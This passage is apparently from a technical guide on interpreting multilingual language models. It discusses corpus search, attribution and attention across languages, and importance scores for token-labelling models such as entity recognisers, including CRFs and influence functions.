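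A program that splits words into morphemes can recover some of this detail, but only where the model's tokens line up with the morphemes. A more reliable test is to change one morpheme and run the model again. Replacing "evlerden" with "evden" ("from the house") removes the plural and leaves a normal Turkish word. If the output hardly changes, the plural probably didn't matter for that sentence.

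### Searching text in another language

exBERT's corpus search takes its grammatical labels from spaCy's small English model, which Hoover and colleagues have users install as part of the set-up. The language models themselves are less of an obstacle, since the software's list of model types includes CamemBERT, a French model, and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa.

The reference text has to be in the language under study. An Arabic model's hidden states for English text would be a poor reference because the model has seen little English in training. A multilingual model could return English matches for a Finnish word, but the histograms would count English categories, which have no label for the case ending Finnish uses to mark "in the house".

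Universal Dependencies, a collection of annotated texts called treebanks, can supply much of what is missing. It labels each word with a part of speech and a grammatical role, using the same scheme for every language, and often adds features such as case and gender. The treebanks that Rust and colleagues used to measure fertility had about 254,000 words for Arabic, 325,000 for Finnish, 1.1 million for Russian and 48,000 for Turkish. Even the Turkish text is longer than *The Wizard of Oz*, the reference text in exBERT's own example, which has roughly 40,000 words.

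Storing BERT-base's hidden states for the Russian treebank would take more than 80 gigabytes at two tokens per word, so a sample may be more practical for treebanks this large.

The labels also need aligning with the tokens. The Arabic treebank treats an attached "and" as a separate word, so one written word can have several labels, and a token can span two of them. exBERT's rule of giving each subword the label of its whole word fails here. A cautious approach is to leave these tokens out of the histograms and report how many there were.

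Universal Dependencies does not label names as standard, so a search for how a model represents people or places needs other data. Rust and colleagues used several datasets that do label names, including FiNER for Finnish news and WikiAnn, which covers many languages. WikiAnn's labels were generated automatically from Wikipedia, so someone who reads the language should check a sample of the matches before treating a histogram as evidence.

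## Do attention patterns and importance scores hold up across languages?

Once a tool has merged subwords into words, a heat map of a Hindi sentence can be as easy to read as an English one, but it may not mean the same thing. Suppose the map for an English film review highlights "dull", while the map for its Hindi translation highlights "but". There are at least three possible causes:

- The model learned Hindi less well, so it relies on cruder clues.
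- The tokeniser cuts the Hindi word for "dull" into several pieces, which split its importance between them.
- The scoring method behaves differently on the Hindi sentence, although the model relies on the same words in both languages.

If the model really relies on cruder clues in Hindi, a faithful map should look different. In the other two cases, the difference misleads the reader.

### Scores for a sentence and its translation

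Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, checked whether scoring methods pick out the same words in a sentence and its translation. The task was natural language inference, in which a model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. They fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on English examples, then tested the models on English and on Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations.

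An alignment program matched the words in each pair of sentences, such as English "8pm" with German "20 Uhr". If "20" scores 0.3 and "Uhr" scores 0.1, the two are added together to give "8pm" a score of 0.4. Zaman and Belinkov then calculated the rank correlation between the English sentence's scores and those carried over from the translation. They also compared the methods' scores with the words people highlighted in English sentences, using a measure that reaches 1 when all the highlighted words rank at the top.

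| Method | Agreement across languages | Agreement with human highlights (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, vector length | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input, average | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients, vector length | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Layer activation, vector length | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Shapley-value sampling | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.55 |
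| LIME | 0.04 | 0.41 |

The correlation depended heavily on how the 768 numbers were turned into one score. With gradient times input, it was 0.72 using the length of the vector and 0.06 using the average, which ranks words exactly as the sum does. This setting is therefore the first thing to check when comparing heat maps between languages.

Zaman and Belinkov treat agreement across languages as a measure of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful method should explain similar inputs and outputs in similar ways. Unlike tests that remove words, theirs never gives the model unnatural text. But it measures consistency, and a method can be consistent without being faithful. Layer activation, which uses the numbers inside a layer and ignores the prediction, still scored 0.70. Ranking words by length would probably also agree fairly well across languages, though it explains nothing about the model.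 The test can also penalise a faithful method if the model uses different clues in German.

Agreement also varied by language. The figures below average over all the methods.

| | Spanish | French | German | Bulgarian | Swahili | Urdu | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with English scores | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy on the task | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

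The correlation between the two rows is 0.83, which suggests that scores differ more from the English ones in languages the model handles less well. Thai doesn't fit this pattern, because it has the best accuracy of the three weak languages but by far the lowest agreement.

The tokeniser may be the cause, because Thai is written without spaces between words. If the software treats a long stretch of Thai as one word, every English word matched to it gets the same score, and the ranking becomes almost meaningless.

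A second result fits this guess. To build the e-XNLI dataset, Zaman and Belinkov computed importance scores for English sentences, highlighted the highest-scoring words and projected the highlights onto translations in 14 other languages. When they scored the translations with the same method, Thai matched its highlights at 0.93, while the other languages ranged from 0.54 to 0.77. If a Thai sentence has only a few long "words", most would contain a highlight, so almost any ranking would score well. Chinese also lacks spaces but scored lowest. However, BERT's tokeniser separates Chinese characters and not Thai ones.

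A model generated the e-XNLI highlights, so they mostly test whether another language agrees with English. People corrected the highlights for 30 examples in each of four languages. The F1 score between the original and corrected versions was 0.68 for Arabic, 0.74 for Turkish, 0.79 for English and 0.85 for Russian.

A year earlier, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multi-Lingual Pre-trained Language Models Reveal Consistent Token Attributions in Different Languages?*, had reached a gloomier conclusion. They applied integrated gradients to mBERT, XLM-R and a related model, XLM, and compared English with up to 12 other languages. Their consistency score is the best total from moving importance from the words of one sentence to the words of the other:

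C = max Σ fᵢⱼ · sim(sᵢ, tⱼ)

Here fᵢⱼ is the amount of importance moved from word i to word j, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors in a shared space. For natural language inference, the scores ranged from about 0.19 for Arabic to 0.35 for Spanish and Chinese. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models give quite different importance to words with the same meaning.

The low scores don't show this, because C can be low even when the importance scores agree perfectly. Suppose two sentences have two words each, every word has half of its sentence's importance, and each word's vector has a similarity of 0.4 with its translation and less with the other word. C is then only 0.4. Other figures in the paper also suggest that C depends more on the word vectors than on the model. The five models' scores for Spanish differed by only about 0.02. On a paraphrase task, the score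 for English and Korean was 0.262 with XLM-R fine-tuned on English and 0.263 with XLM-R fine-tuned on Korean.

### Is it the tokeniser or the model?

In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zhao and Aletras (2024) compared mBERT and XLM-R with single-language versions of BERT and RoBERTa within each of five languages. They used three tasks per language and five scoring methods, two of them based on attention.

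They measured comprehensiveness (how much the prediction degrades when the top-scoring tokens are removed) and sufficiency (how well the prediction is preserved when only those tokens are kept). They rescaled both so that higher is better, then divided each by its value for random scores, so a value of 1 is no better than chance. The table gives comprehensiveness, averaged over tasks and methods.

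| Language | Single-language RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.59 | 1.21 |
| French | 1.51 | 1.06 |
| Spanish | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Chinese | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.10 | 1.08 |

For XLM-R, the scores beat chance by a fair margin only in English. The tasks differed between languages, so language may not be the cause, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a method tested on English will work in other languages.

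XLM-R was more accurate than French RoBERTa on the same French tasks (0.851 against 0.822), yet its importance scores were much less faithful, so poor performance in French doesn't explain the difference. mBERT's scores, however, were usually more faithful than those of single-language BERT models. In French, comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, was 1.26 for mBERT and 1.06 for French BERT.

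Zhao and Aletras give two explanations, model size and tokenisation. The gap in sufficiency nearly doubled when they replaced XLM-R with its large version. XLM-R's tokeniser also splits words into more pieces than the single-language models' tokenisers do, while mBERT's splits them into only slightly more. Across three languages and both pairs of models, the difference in fertility (the average number of tokens per word) had a correlation of −0.91 with the difference in comprehensiveness. This correlation is based on only six data points, and the pairs with the bigger difference in fertility also have the bigger difference in size.

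Most of the size difference between XLM-R (278 million parameters) and French RoBERTa (124 million) comes from their vocabularies. Both models store 768 numbers for each token, so XLM-R uses 192 million parameters for its 250,000 tokens, while French RoBERTa uses about 38 million for its 50,000. Both have roughly 86 million left for the layers that process the text.

The best evidence comes from swapping tokenisers. Zhao and Aletras gave XLM-R the tokeniser of French RoBERTa and built vectors for the new tokens from XLM-R's existing ones. They did much the same with an English RoBERTa. The figures are averages over the five scoring methods.

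| Model, tested on French | Tokeniser | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | French | 1.51 | 1.24 |
| English RoBERTa, adapted | French | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| XLM-R, adapted | French | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| XLM-R | Its own | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The new tokeniser closed about 70% of the gap between XLM-R and French RoBERTa on both measures. This strongly suggests that tokenisation causes much of the gap, although the swap also changed the token vectors, and Zhao and Aletras tried it only in French.

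The test may be part of the problem, because it removes a fixed share of the tokens, such as 10%, which can leave recognisable fragments of split words behind. Zhao and Aletras also used a "soft" version that weakens each token according to its score instead of keeping or removing it. With this version, the differences between multilingual and single-language models almost vanished; the largest was 0.051. But many of the soft results were so close to 1 that the test could hardly have detected a difference.

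The designs differ in what they can rule out.

| Comparison | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|
| One model, a sentence and its translation | The model's knowledge, the tokeniser or the scoring method |
| One language, two models | The models' training, size or tokenisers |
| One model and language, two tokenisers | The new token vectors, or a test that depends on token length |
| One model and sentence, several scoring methods | The scoring methods |

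A study that compares only translations can narrow down the possible causes of a difference in importance scores by using sentences that the model gets right in both languages. The scoring method is then a less likely cause if several methods' scores shift in the same way, but a likely one if only that method's scores shift.

### Agreement with human readers

People have now marked the important words in a few datasets in languages other than English. For *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?* (Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues, 2022), two native speakers of each language marked the words that supported the label in 250 film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian.

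In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) used this data to test four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They asked each model to classify a sentence and then pick out the words that mattered. These self-explanations are text generated by the model, not calculated importance scores.

A model's accuracy in a language is a poor guide to whether its highlights will look sensible to a native speaker. Models' agreement with people on which words mattered, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The exceptions were Mistral, with 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian, and Gemma, with 0.33 in Danish. Yet Mistral had F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.97 for classifying these sentences. Llama was the weakest classifier in Danish, with an F1 score of 0.84, but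 its agreement with people was still between 0.4 and 0.6.

Brandl and Eberle also calculated gradient-based scores for these models. The scores tended to emphasise structural and formatting tokens, which would make a heat map hard to interpret in any language.

*MFTCXplain* (2025) tests a harder task, explaining why tweets are hateful. It finds that agreement between the models' explanations and human ones varies widely between English, Italian, Portuguese and Persian, and with the wording of the prompt. The models' explanations were much longer than the human ones, which lowers the overlap even if they contain the right words. All of these comparisons measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

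### Do the same attention heads do the same job?

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) found that some of BERT's attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its subject, and identify them much better than simple rules do. No single head captured the whole structure of a sentence much better than a trivial rule. They tested only English, where word order is fairly rigid, so a head that looks grammatical may just attend to a fixed position.

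Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, repeated the experiment with mBERT in 18 languages, using 1,000 sentences with professional translations. They merged subwords into words and, for each pair of words, multiplied the attention weights in the two directions. An algorithm then found the tree of links with the highest total, and they counted how many of its links matched those drawn by linguists. The baseline links each word to its neighbour.

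| Language | Best head (% of links correct) | Linking neighbours (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 53 | 40 | 13 |
| English | 47 | 36 | 11 |
| Spanish | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Korean | 64 | 55 | 9 |
| Finnish | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| Arabic | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Turkish | 55 | 52 | 3 |
| French | 41 | 40 | 1 |
| Chinese | 42 | 41 | 1 |

The best head beat the baseline in all 18 languages, but the gain over the baseline matters more than the raw score. The best head scored 55% in Turkish and 47% in English, but in Turkish it barely improved on linking neighbouring words. Ravishankar and colleagues picked the best of 144 heads for each language, so a gain of one point could easily be luck.

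Some heads had the same function in different languages. Head 8 of layer 10 was the best in seven languages. Head 9 of layer 3 linked subjects to their verbs 60% of the time in English and 52% in Hindi. Always guessing the most common distance between subject and verb is right 39% of the time in English but only 10% in Hindi, where the object often stands between them. A head that only attended to a fixed distance would have done badly in Hindi, so the 52% is good evidence that this head tracks subjects. But the best heads for direct objects varied a lot between languages.

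Ravishankar and colleagues suspect that tokenisation explains the Chinese result. mBERT receives Chinese one character at a time, so its heads may be joining characters into words, and merging the tokens hides this. Results from training mBERT to parse sentences support this explanation. The best head's score rose from 47% to 71% in English and from 53% to 76% in Arabic, but fell from 42% to 38% in Chinese.

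They could not explain the French result. Spanish, a closely related language, gained ten points, and the models in Zaman and Belinkov's tests were about equally accurate in both languages. Neither the models' knowledge of French nor the language's type of grammar convincingly explains the result, so a weak pattern in one language can have a cause that nobody has identified.

*Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares which heads matter for a task in different languages. The researchers fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R for three labelling tasks, each in nine languages. One task, slot filling, marks the details of a request, such as a departure city. The researchers ranked the heads in each language by gradient size and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of languages.

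| Task | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.67–0.87 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Named entity recognition | 0.38–0.87 | 0.86–0.97 |
| Slot filling | 0.62–0.89 | 0.90–0.98 |

Ma and colleagues concluded that the same attention heads are important across languages. The correlations between languages are very high for XLM-R. For mBERT, every correlation below 0.65 in entity recognition involves Urdu, but the training data may explain this. The Urdu training set had about 290,000 examples, compared with 15,000 for English and 800 for Japanese, and Urdu did not stand out in tagging.

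However, the ranking of heads was only loosely related to the models' results. Ma and colleagues trained mBERT to recognise entities in English, removed heads and tested it on eight other languages. In five of them, removing random heads hurt performance more than removing the top-ranked ones. mBERT also seems to have many heads it doesn't need. *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (2021) reports that removing a random half of its heads lowered accuracy on English tasks by only about 2%.

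Results for other tasks are mixed:

- *It's All in the Heads* (2021) uses attention heads to work out what a pronoun refers to when this takes common sense. According to Yandex Research's *A few attention heads for reasoning in multiple languages*, the same small set of heads does this in different languages.
- *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) lists the 20 most important heads per language for natural language inference. Only two heads are on every list. The paper uses BertViz to draw one of these and a head that matters only for particular languages.

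A user who finds an interesting head in English can therefore reasonably start with the same head in another language. But the head still needs to be tested in that language, ideally against a simple rule such as "attend to the previous word".

### Large models and English explanations

More recent work on large models suggests that they share more than a few attention heads between languages. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, for words that carry much of the meaning, the logit lens often decoded the hidden states to English before the model produced the word in French, German, Dutch or Chinese. In a second experiment, the researchers steered the models' output by adding a vector to the hidden states. This worked better when they had computed the vector from English text, even though the model was reading and writing another language.

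This supports using English to form hypotheses about a model's middle layers, at least for the languages in the study, but not copying importance scores from an English sentence to its translation. The scores apply to input tokens, which the model has to process before it reaches any shared representation. That processing depends on the tokeniser, the word order and how well the model handles the language, so two sentences could lead to the same internal concept through quite different words.

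Explaining a decision in English can also change which words a model cites as evidence. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models had to choose a label, copy out the words that supported it and explain their choice, either in the language of the text or in English. Banerjee and colleagues then masked the copied words and counted how often the label changed. These are the results for Qwen on Hindi texts.

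| Task | Label changed: explained in Hindi | Label changed: explained in English | Overlap with human highlights: Hindi | Overlap with human highlights: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 72% | 46% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Fact checking | 58% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech | 62% | 57% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Masking the evidence changed the label less often with English explanations in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point. The text, model and tokeniser can't explain the difference because they were the same in both conditions. For inference and fact checking, the evidence often matched human highlights better with English explanations, even though it was less necessary to the prediction.

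In one Hindi example, a woman took an umbrella because it was raining, and the model had to classify whether she used an umbrella because of the rain. Its Hindi explanation cited the words for both rain and umbrella, and masking them changed its answer. Its English explanation cited only the word for rain, and masking that word did not change the answer.

Comparing languages with each other is harder, even in this study. On fact checking, masking the evidence changed 27% of Qwen's labels when both text and explanation were in English and 93% when both were in Chinese. The Chinese evidence may have been better, or Qwen's labels may change more easily when any Chinese words are masked. Masking the same number of random words in both languages would help distinguish between these explanations.

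## What changes when the model labels every token?

A single heat map can show which words supported a classifier's decision about a whole text. A model that labels every token makes a decision at each position, and each decision needs its own heat map.

The number of importance scores therefore grows with the square of the text's length.

| What to explain | Targets | Scores for 20 tokens | Scores for 200 tokens |
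|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier's predicted label | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| A labeller's predicted tags | 1 per token | 400 | 40,000 |
| All nine BIO tags at every token | 9 per token | 3,600 | 360,000 |

The 400 scores for the predicted tags fill a square table, with a row for each tag and a column for each input token. The table looks like an attention map, but each score estimates how much the column's token contributed to the row's tag, while an attention weight shows only how strongly one head in one layer attended from one token to another.

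A single heat map that averages the rows mostly explains why the model tagged words as O, because most words in ordinary text lie outside any entity. If "in" scores 0.6 for the tag of "Brooklyn" and zero for the other 19 tags in a text, its average is 0.03 and its colour almost disappears.

Labelling every token also changes which scoring methods take the least computation. Masking one token and running the model again shows how every tag score at every position changes, so occlusion needs only 21 runs to produce all 3,600 importance scores. Gradient methods need a backward pass for each target, which means 20 passes for the predicted tags and 180 for all of them. At 50 steps per target, integrated gradients needs 1,000 passes for the predicted tags alone.

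### Choosing a target

Anyone who computes importance scores for a model that labels every token has to choose which position and tag to explain, and an alternative to compare the tag with. For entities longer than one token, they also need a rule for combining positions.

When a word has the wrong tag, it is easy to pick which position to explain but less obvious which tag to explain. Suppose the model gives "Brooklyn" the tag B-ORG (an organisation begins) when the right answer is B-LOC. Scores for B-ORG show which words supported the mistake, and scores for B-LOC show which words supported the right answer. Some words may support both. Scores for the difference between the two tags show which words led the model to choose B-ORG over B-LOC.

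The choice of alternative tag can change which words are highlighted, even when the model's prediction is right. "Washington" can be a person or a team, and its capital letter may be enough to show that it is a name. Comparing B-PER with O might therefore highlight "Washington", while comparing B-PER with B-ORG might highlight "born" and "slavery" later in the sentence. Using a tag's raw score involves no comparison, while using its log-probability compares the tag with all the others at once, because softmax divides by a total over all tags.

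Explaining where a name ends can involve a word outside it. To find out why the model stopped after "York" in "New York officials", one would compare the labels O and I-LOC at "officials".

For the last choice, suppose the model gives the right tags to the four pieces of "Sylvain" with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.60, and masking "is" lowers the 0.60 to 0.30.

| Rule for combining the four pieces | Full sentence | "is" masked | Score of "is" |
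|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Smallest | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The average makes "is" look unimportant, although masking it probably stops the model from labelling the whole name correctly. Strict evaluation of entity recognition counts an entity as correct only if its type, start and end are all correct, so the product or the smallest value is closer to what users care about than the average.

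### Three targets for one name

The next example uses raw scores and a model that labels all four pieces of "Sylvain", tagging S as B-PER and the other three as I-PER. All the numbers are invented.

| Word masked | B-PER at S | Person tags, all four pieces | O, all four pieces | Person minus O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| is | 4 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| in | 6 | 19 | 6 | 13 |
| Brooklyn | 5 | 16 | −1 | 17 |

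Subtracting each row from the first gives the importance scores for three possible targets.

| Word | First tag | Whole span | Span against "outside" |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | **2** | 2 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 1 | **5** |
| Brooklyn | 1 | **4** | 1 |

The most important word is different for each target. "Is" matters most for starting a person's name at S, while "Brooklyn" gives the most support to the person tags as a whole. Both words raise the scores for O almost as much as the scores for person, so they do little to separate a person's name from ordinary text. "In" matters most for that separation because it lowers the scores for O by 4, though it barely supports the person tags. The caption "importance for Sylvain" alone could describe any of these columns.

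A tool can fill in the third column without running the model again if it has stored the scores for each position and tag. With occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values, adding or subtracting the scores for two targets gives the scores for their sum or difference. This doesn't work for products of probabilities or for unsigned scores such as gradient lengths.

### When a word explains its own tag

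The heat map for the tag of "Brooklyn" is often darkest at "Brooklyn" itself, because the final hidden state at that position still holds information about the word. A BERT classifier instead relies on the [CLS] token, which starts out the same in every text.

Silvestri, Damiano and colleagues (2025) seem to have found this pattern in *Towards explainability framework for cybersecurity domain*. They fine-tuned SecureBERT, a model trained on security texts, to find names of malware, vulnerabilities and the like, then applied Captum to it. These were the most influential tokens for five entity types.

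| Top token | Entity type | Score | Where it stands in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT | Malware | 0.82 | At the start of "APT29" |
| CVE- | Vulnerability | 0.79 | At the start of "CVE-2023-1234" |
| http:// | Indicator | 0.75 | At the start of a web address, after "Malicious URL" |
| Windows | System | 0.68 | Before "registry keys" |
| Microsoft | Organisation | 0.61 | Before "security advisory" |

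All five tokens appear to belong to the entity, and none is a context word such as "malicious". This is plausible, since a string that starts with "CVE-" hardly needs context to be recognised. But Silvestri and colleagues describe several scoring methods without saying which one produced these numbers, or how they turned a multi-token entity into one target. They also don't report testing whether removing the tokens changed the tags.

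A high score for the word being labelled may be faithful, because the model may have learnt that "Brooklyn" is a place. But that score can hide the scores of the other words. If "Brooklyn" scores 8 and "in" scores 1.5, dividing by the largest score reduces "in" to 0.19. Printing the labelled word's score separately and using the colour scale only for the other words helps. Replacing the name with an unfamiliar one shows whether the model can label it from context alone.

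### Labels on the first subword

Many labellers learn a tag only for the first piece of each word. Younes gives the example of the Arabic first name "Nadim", which the tokeniser splits into Na, ##di and ##m. During fine-tuning, Na has the label B-PER, and the other two pieces have the special value −100, which makes the software leave them out of the loss.

The output layer still produces nine scores at each of the pieces ##di and ##m, but fine-tuning never compares them with a correct answer. A tool that draws a heat map for every token will explain these scores too, although nobody uses them. A tool should explain only the scores at Na, but keep all three pieces in the heat map as inputs, because ##di and ##m can affect the tag at Na through attention.

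Explaining only the tags at labelled positions reduces the number of scores. The Brooklyn sentence has ten tokens but only five labelled positions (S, "is", "in", "Brooklyn" and the full stop), so its predicted tags need 50 scores instead of 100.

Younes's software can also put the label on the last piece or on all of them. He uses the first piece because this changes the structure of the data least. If every piece is labelled and an explanation's target adds up the scores at all labelled pieces, a name split into four pieces counts four times as much as a name in one piece.

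A word's first piece may be ambiguous by itself. In one of Younes's Arabic sentences, the word for "Catalan" begins with the piece "Kat", which also occurs in his training data in "State of Katanga", where it has the tag B-LOC. He reports the model's prediction for "Kat" in the Catalan sentence as B-LOC in one place and O in another. The example therefore shows how the model could confuse the two words, but not whether it did. Masking the remaining pieces of the word for "Catalan" would show whether the model uses them to tell the two apart.

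### When tags depend on each other

Some labellers end with a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that chooses all the tags together. It adds up the model's score s for each tag and a learned transition score T for each pair of neighbouring tags:

score of a tag sequence = Σₜ [s(tagₜ) + T(tagₜ₋₁, tagₜ)]

The CRF picks the tag sequence with the highest total score. It can learn to avoid impossible sequences, such as O followed by I-LOC, but the evidence for one word's tag can then come from a neighbour.

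Suppose a model labels "New York" in the phrase "in New York". The transition from B-LOC to I-LOC scores 1, the transition from O to I-LOC scores −5 and all others score 0. The tag scores are invented, and the table leaves out the other tags.

| | New: O | New: B-LOC | York: O | York: B-LOC | York: I-LOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "in" masked | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

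In the full sentence, B-LOC followed by I-LOC has the highest score, 1.8 + 3.0 + 1 = 5.8. With "in" masked, the best sequence is O followed by B-LOC, which scores 3.0. Masking "in" changes the tag of "New" from B-LOC to O without changing any of the scores at "New", so a heat map for the B-LOC score at "New" would give "in" an importance of zero.

One remedy is to use the probability of B-LOC at "New", summed over every possible tag sequence. It falls from 0.91 to 0.47 when "in" is masked, so "in" scores 0.44. Another option is to hold the neighbouring tags fixed. With "York" fixed as I-LOC, the probability of B-LOC at "New" is 0.997 with or without "in", so "in" scores zero again.

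*Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) bases its target on this second kind of probability. It is suited to explaining why a word has its tag given the tags around it, but it hides the influence of any word that affects that tag only through a neighbouring tag.

Models without a CRF, including those Younes compares, don't have this complication. Their output layer scores each position separately, so tags can affect each other only through the hidden states.

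### Deleting words moves the target

Deleting a word to test its importance is risky with a labeller because it shifts the positions of the words after it. Counting from zero, "Brooklyn" is token 7 of the Brooklyn sentence. Deleting "is" moves "Brooklyn" to position 6 and the full stop to position 7. A program that still reads the B-LOC score at position 7 will get the full stop's much lower score, making "is" look extremely important. Deleting "Sylvain" shifts the later tokens by four positions.

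Deleting a word shifts the position of every token after it, so the program has to track the word itself instead of its position number, or use a mask that keeps the length the same. If each piece of an earlier word is replaced with one mask token, "Brooklyn" stays at position 7. Deletion also can't measure how much "Brooklyn" matters for its own tag, because deleting it leaves nothing to label. Faithfulness tests that remove the top-scoring words have the same problem, since the highest-scoring word is often the one whose tag is being tested.

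### One map for each predicted tag

Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) show in *AllenNLP Interpret* how a general tool can handle labelling. (This is Eric Wallace, not Jain's co-author Byron Wallace.) The toolkit runs the model to get its predictions. It then makes a separate copy of the example for each predicted tag, computes a loss for that part of the output alone, and follows the gradient back to the input. A sentence with three tagged names therefore produces three heat maps.

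The loss uses the model's own prediction as the label, so the scores concern the tag the model chose, even if that tag is wrong. The toolkit uses only the length of each token's gradient vector, so the scores are unsigned.

AllenNLP Interpret also offers input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word with the smallest gradient as long as the prediction stays the same. In Wallace and colleagues' example, "named" was enough for the model to tag a person, "at" an organisation and "in downtown" a location, presumably with the name still in place. These results are easier to read than a heat map and suggest simple rules that the model may have learnt.

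The words "in downtown" come from a single sentence, however, and Wallace and colleagues don't evaluate the method on entity recognition. They also point out that the shortened inputs are usually nonsensical, even though the model is very confident about them. "In downtown" may be enough for this sentence but irrelevant in others. Putting it in front of many different names, including names of people, would test whether the model follows a general rule.

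### Explaining a whole region

*EXSEQREG* (Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli, 2020) explains the predicted type of a whole entity instead of the tag of each word. It uses the term "region" for the words that one prediction covers. Its running example is the Turkish name "Ali Sami Yen Stadyumu" (Ali Sami Yen Stadium), a region of four words. With 13 possible tags per word, this region has 13⁴ = 28,561 possible tag sequences.

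Güngör and colleagues keep only the tag sequences that label the region as exactly one entity or place all of it outside, which leaves one sequence for each entity type and one for "outside". They add up the tag scores along each sequence and apply softmax to the totals, which turns labelling into ordinary classification with one probability per type. The explanation therefore targets the type of the whole span, compared with every other type. Because the region's boundaries are fixed, the method can't explain why the model began or ended the name where it did.

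The method scores grammatical features, not words. The model is a BiLSTM with a CRF, and its input includes the possible grammatical analyses of each word. The method removes one feature at a time, such as a case ending, from all the words in the region and records how the probability of each type changes. A linear model then turns these changes into importance scores, coding a feature as 1 if it is present, −1 if it was removed and 0 if it was never there.

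In Finnish, the features that most supported a location included the case endings for "in", "into", "out of" and "at". In Turkish, the mark for a proper noun came first for people, places and organisations alike. Both results make sense, but three checks gave a less tidy picture:

- Güngör and colleagues compared the Finnish scores with the rules of a hand-written entity tagger. For locations, all seven features that the method ranked as important also appear in the rules. For time expressions only one of eight does, and over the five most common types the figure is 18 of 40.
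- A Turkish feature called "Almost" ranked high for locations and organisations, although it is rare and hardly ever belongs to the correct analysis of a word. Güngör and colleagues suspect that removing it makes a wrong analysis look more likely to the model, so the score may come from the removal itself.
- They also retrained the Finnish model without particular features. Removing either of the two top features for locations hurt performance on locations less, on average, than removing one of eight features from the middle of the ranking. The gap was 1.31 points of F1 for one and 1.07 for the other.

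The last result went against their expectations. They suggest that other features that often occur with the top ones made up for the loss. That is possible, and a retrained model can learn to use different evidence, so the test reveals little about what the original model relied on. A more direct test would have been to remove the top features from the original model's input and count how many entities change type.

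The method also ignores the words around a name, so it cannot find clues like "in downtown". Güngör and colleagues plan to include these words.

### Tracing a tag to the training data

A heat map can show that "Manchester" made a model tag part of "Manchester United" as a location, but not where the model learnt to do this. Jain and colleagues look for the cause in the training data, where annotators had often labelled city names within football club names as locations.

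They define the influence of a training label on a test label as the change in the test label's loss if the model had trained without that training label. Retraining for every label would take far too long, so they estimate the change from gradients:

influence ≈ −∇L(test label) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(training label)

L is the negative log of the conditional probability above, and H measures the curvature of the overall training loss. If the two gradients point the same way, training on one label also reduces the loss on the other.

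Jain and colleagues checked the formula on a simple linear model by removing 400 training labels one after another and retraining the model each time. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.89. For transformers, they leave out H and use only the final layer's gradients, and this check doesn't cover those shortcuts.

Their main experiment used summaries of medical trials. Crowdworkers had labelled the treatments in the training texts, sometimes including the dose. Medical experts had labelled the test texts and left doses out. For each dose that the model wrongly tagged as part of a treatment, Jain and colleagues looked up the training examples with the most influence for and against the correct label, and checked whether the two groups labelled doses in opposite ways.

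| Method | Conflict found between the top examples | Conflict found at the exact tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of whole examples on whole examples | 35.4% | – |
| Influence of single labels on single labels | 97.9% | 85.4% |
| Most similar tokens | 87.5% | 83.3% |

Measuring influence for a single label made a large difference. An influence score for a whole sentence combines the dose label with every other label in the sentence, much as an averaged heat map does. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 48, so the sample was probably small.

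The method in the last row is much simpler. Like exBERT's corpus search, it looks for training tokens with similar hidden states. It did almost as well, but only because Jain and colleagues set it to find one similar token with the same label and one with a different label. Someone who doesn't yet suspect a conflict wouldn't know to look for both.

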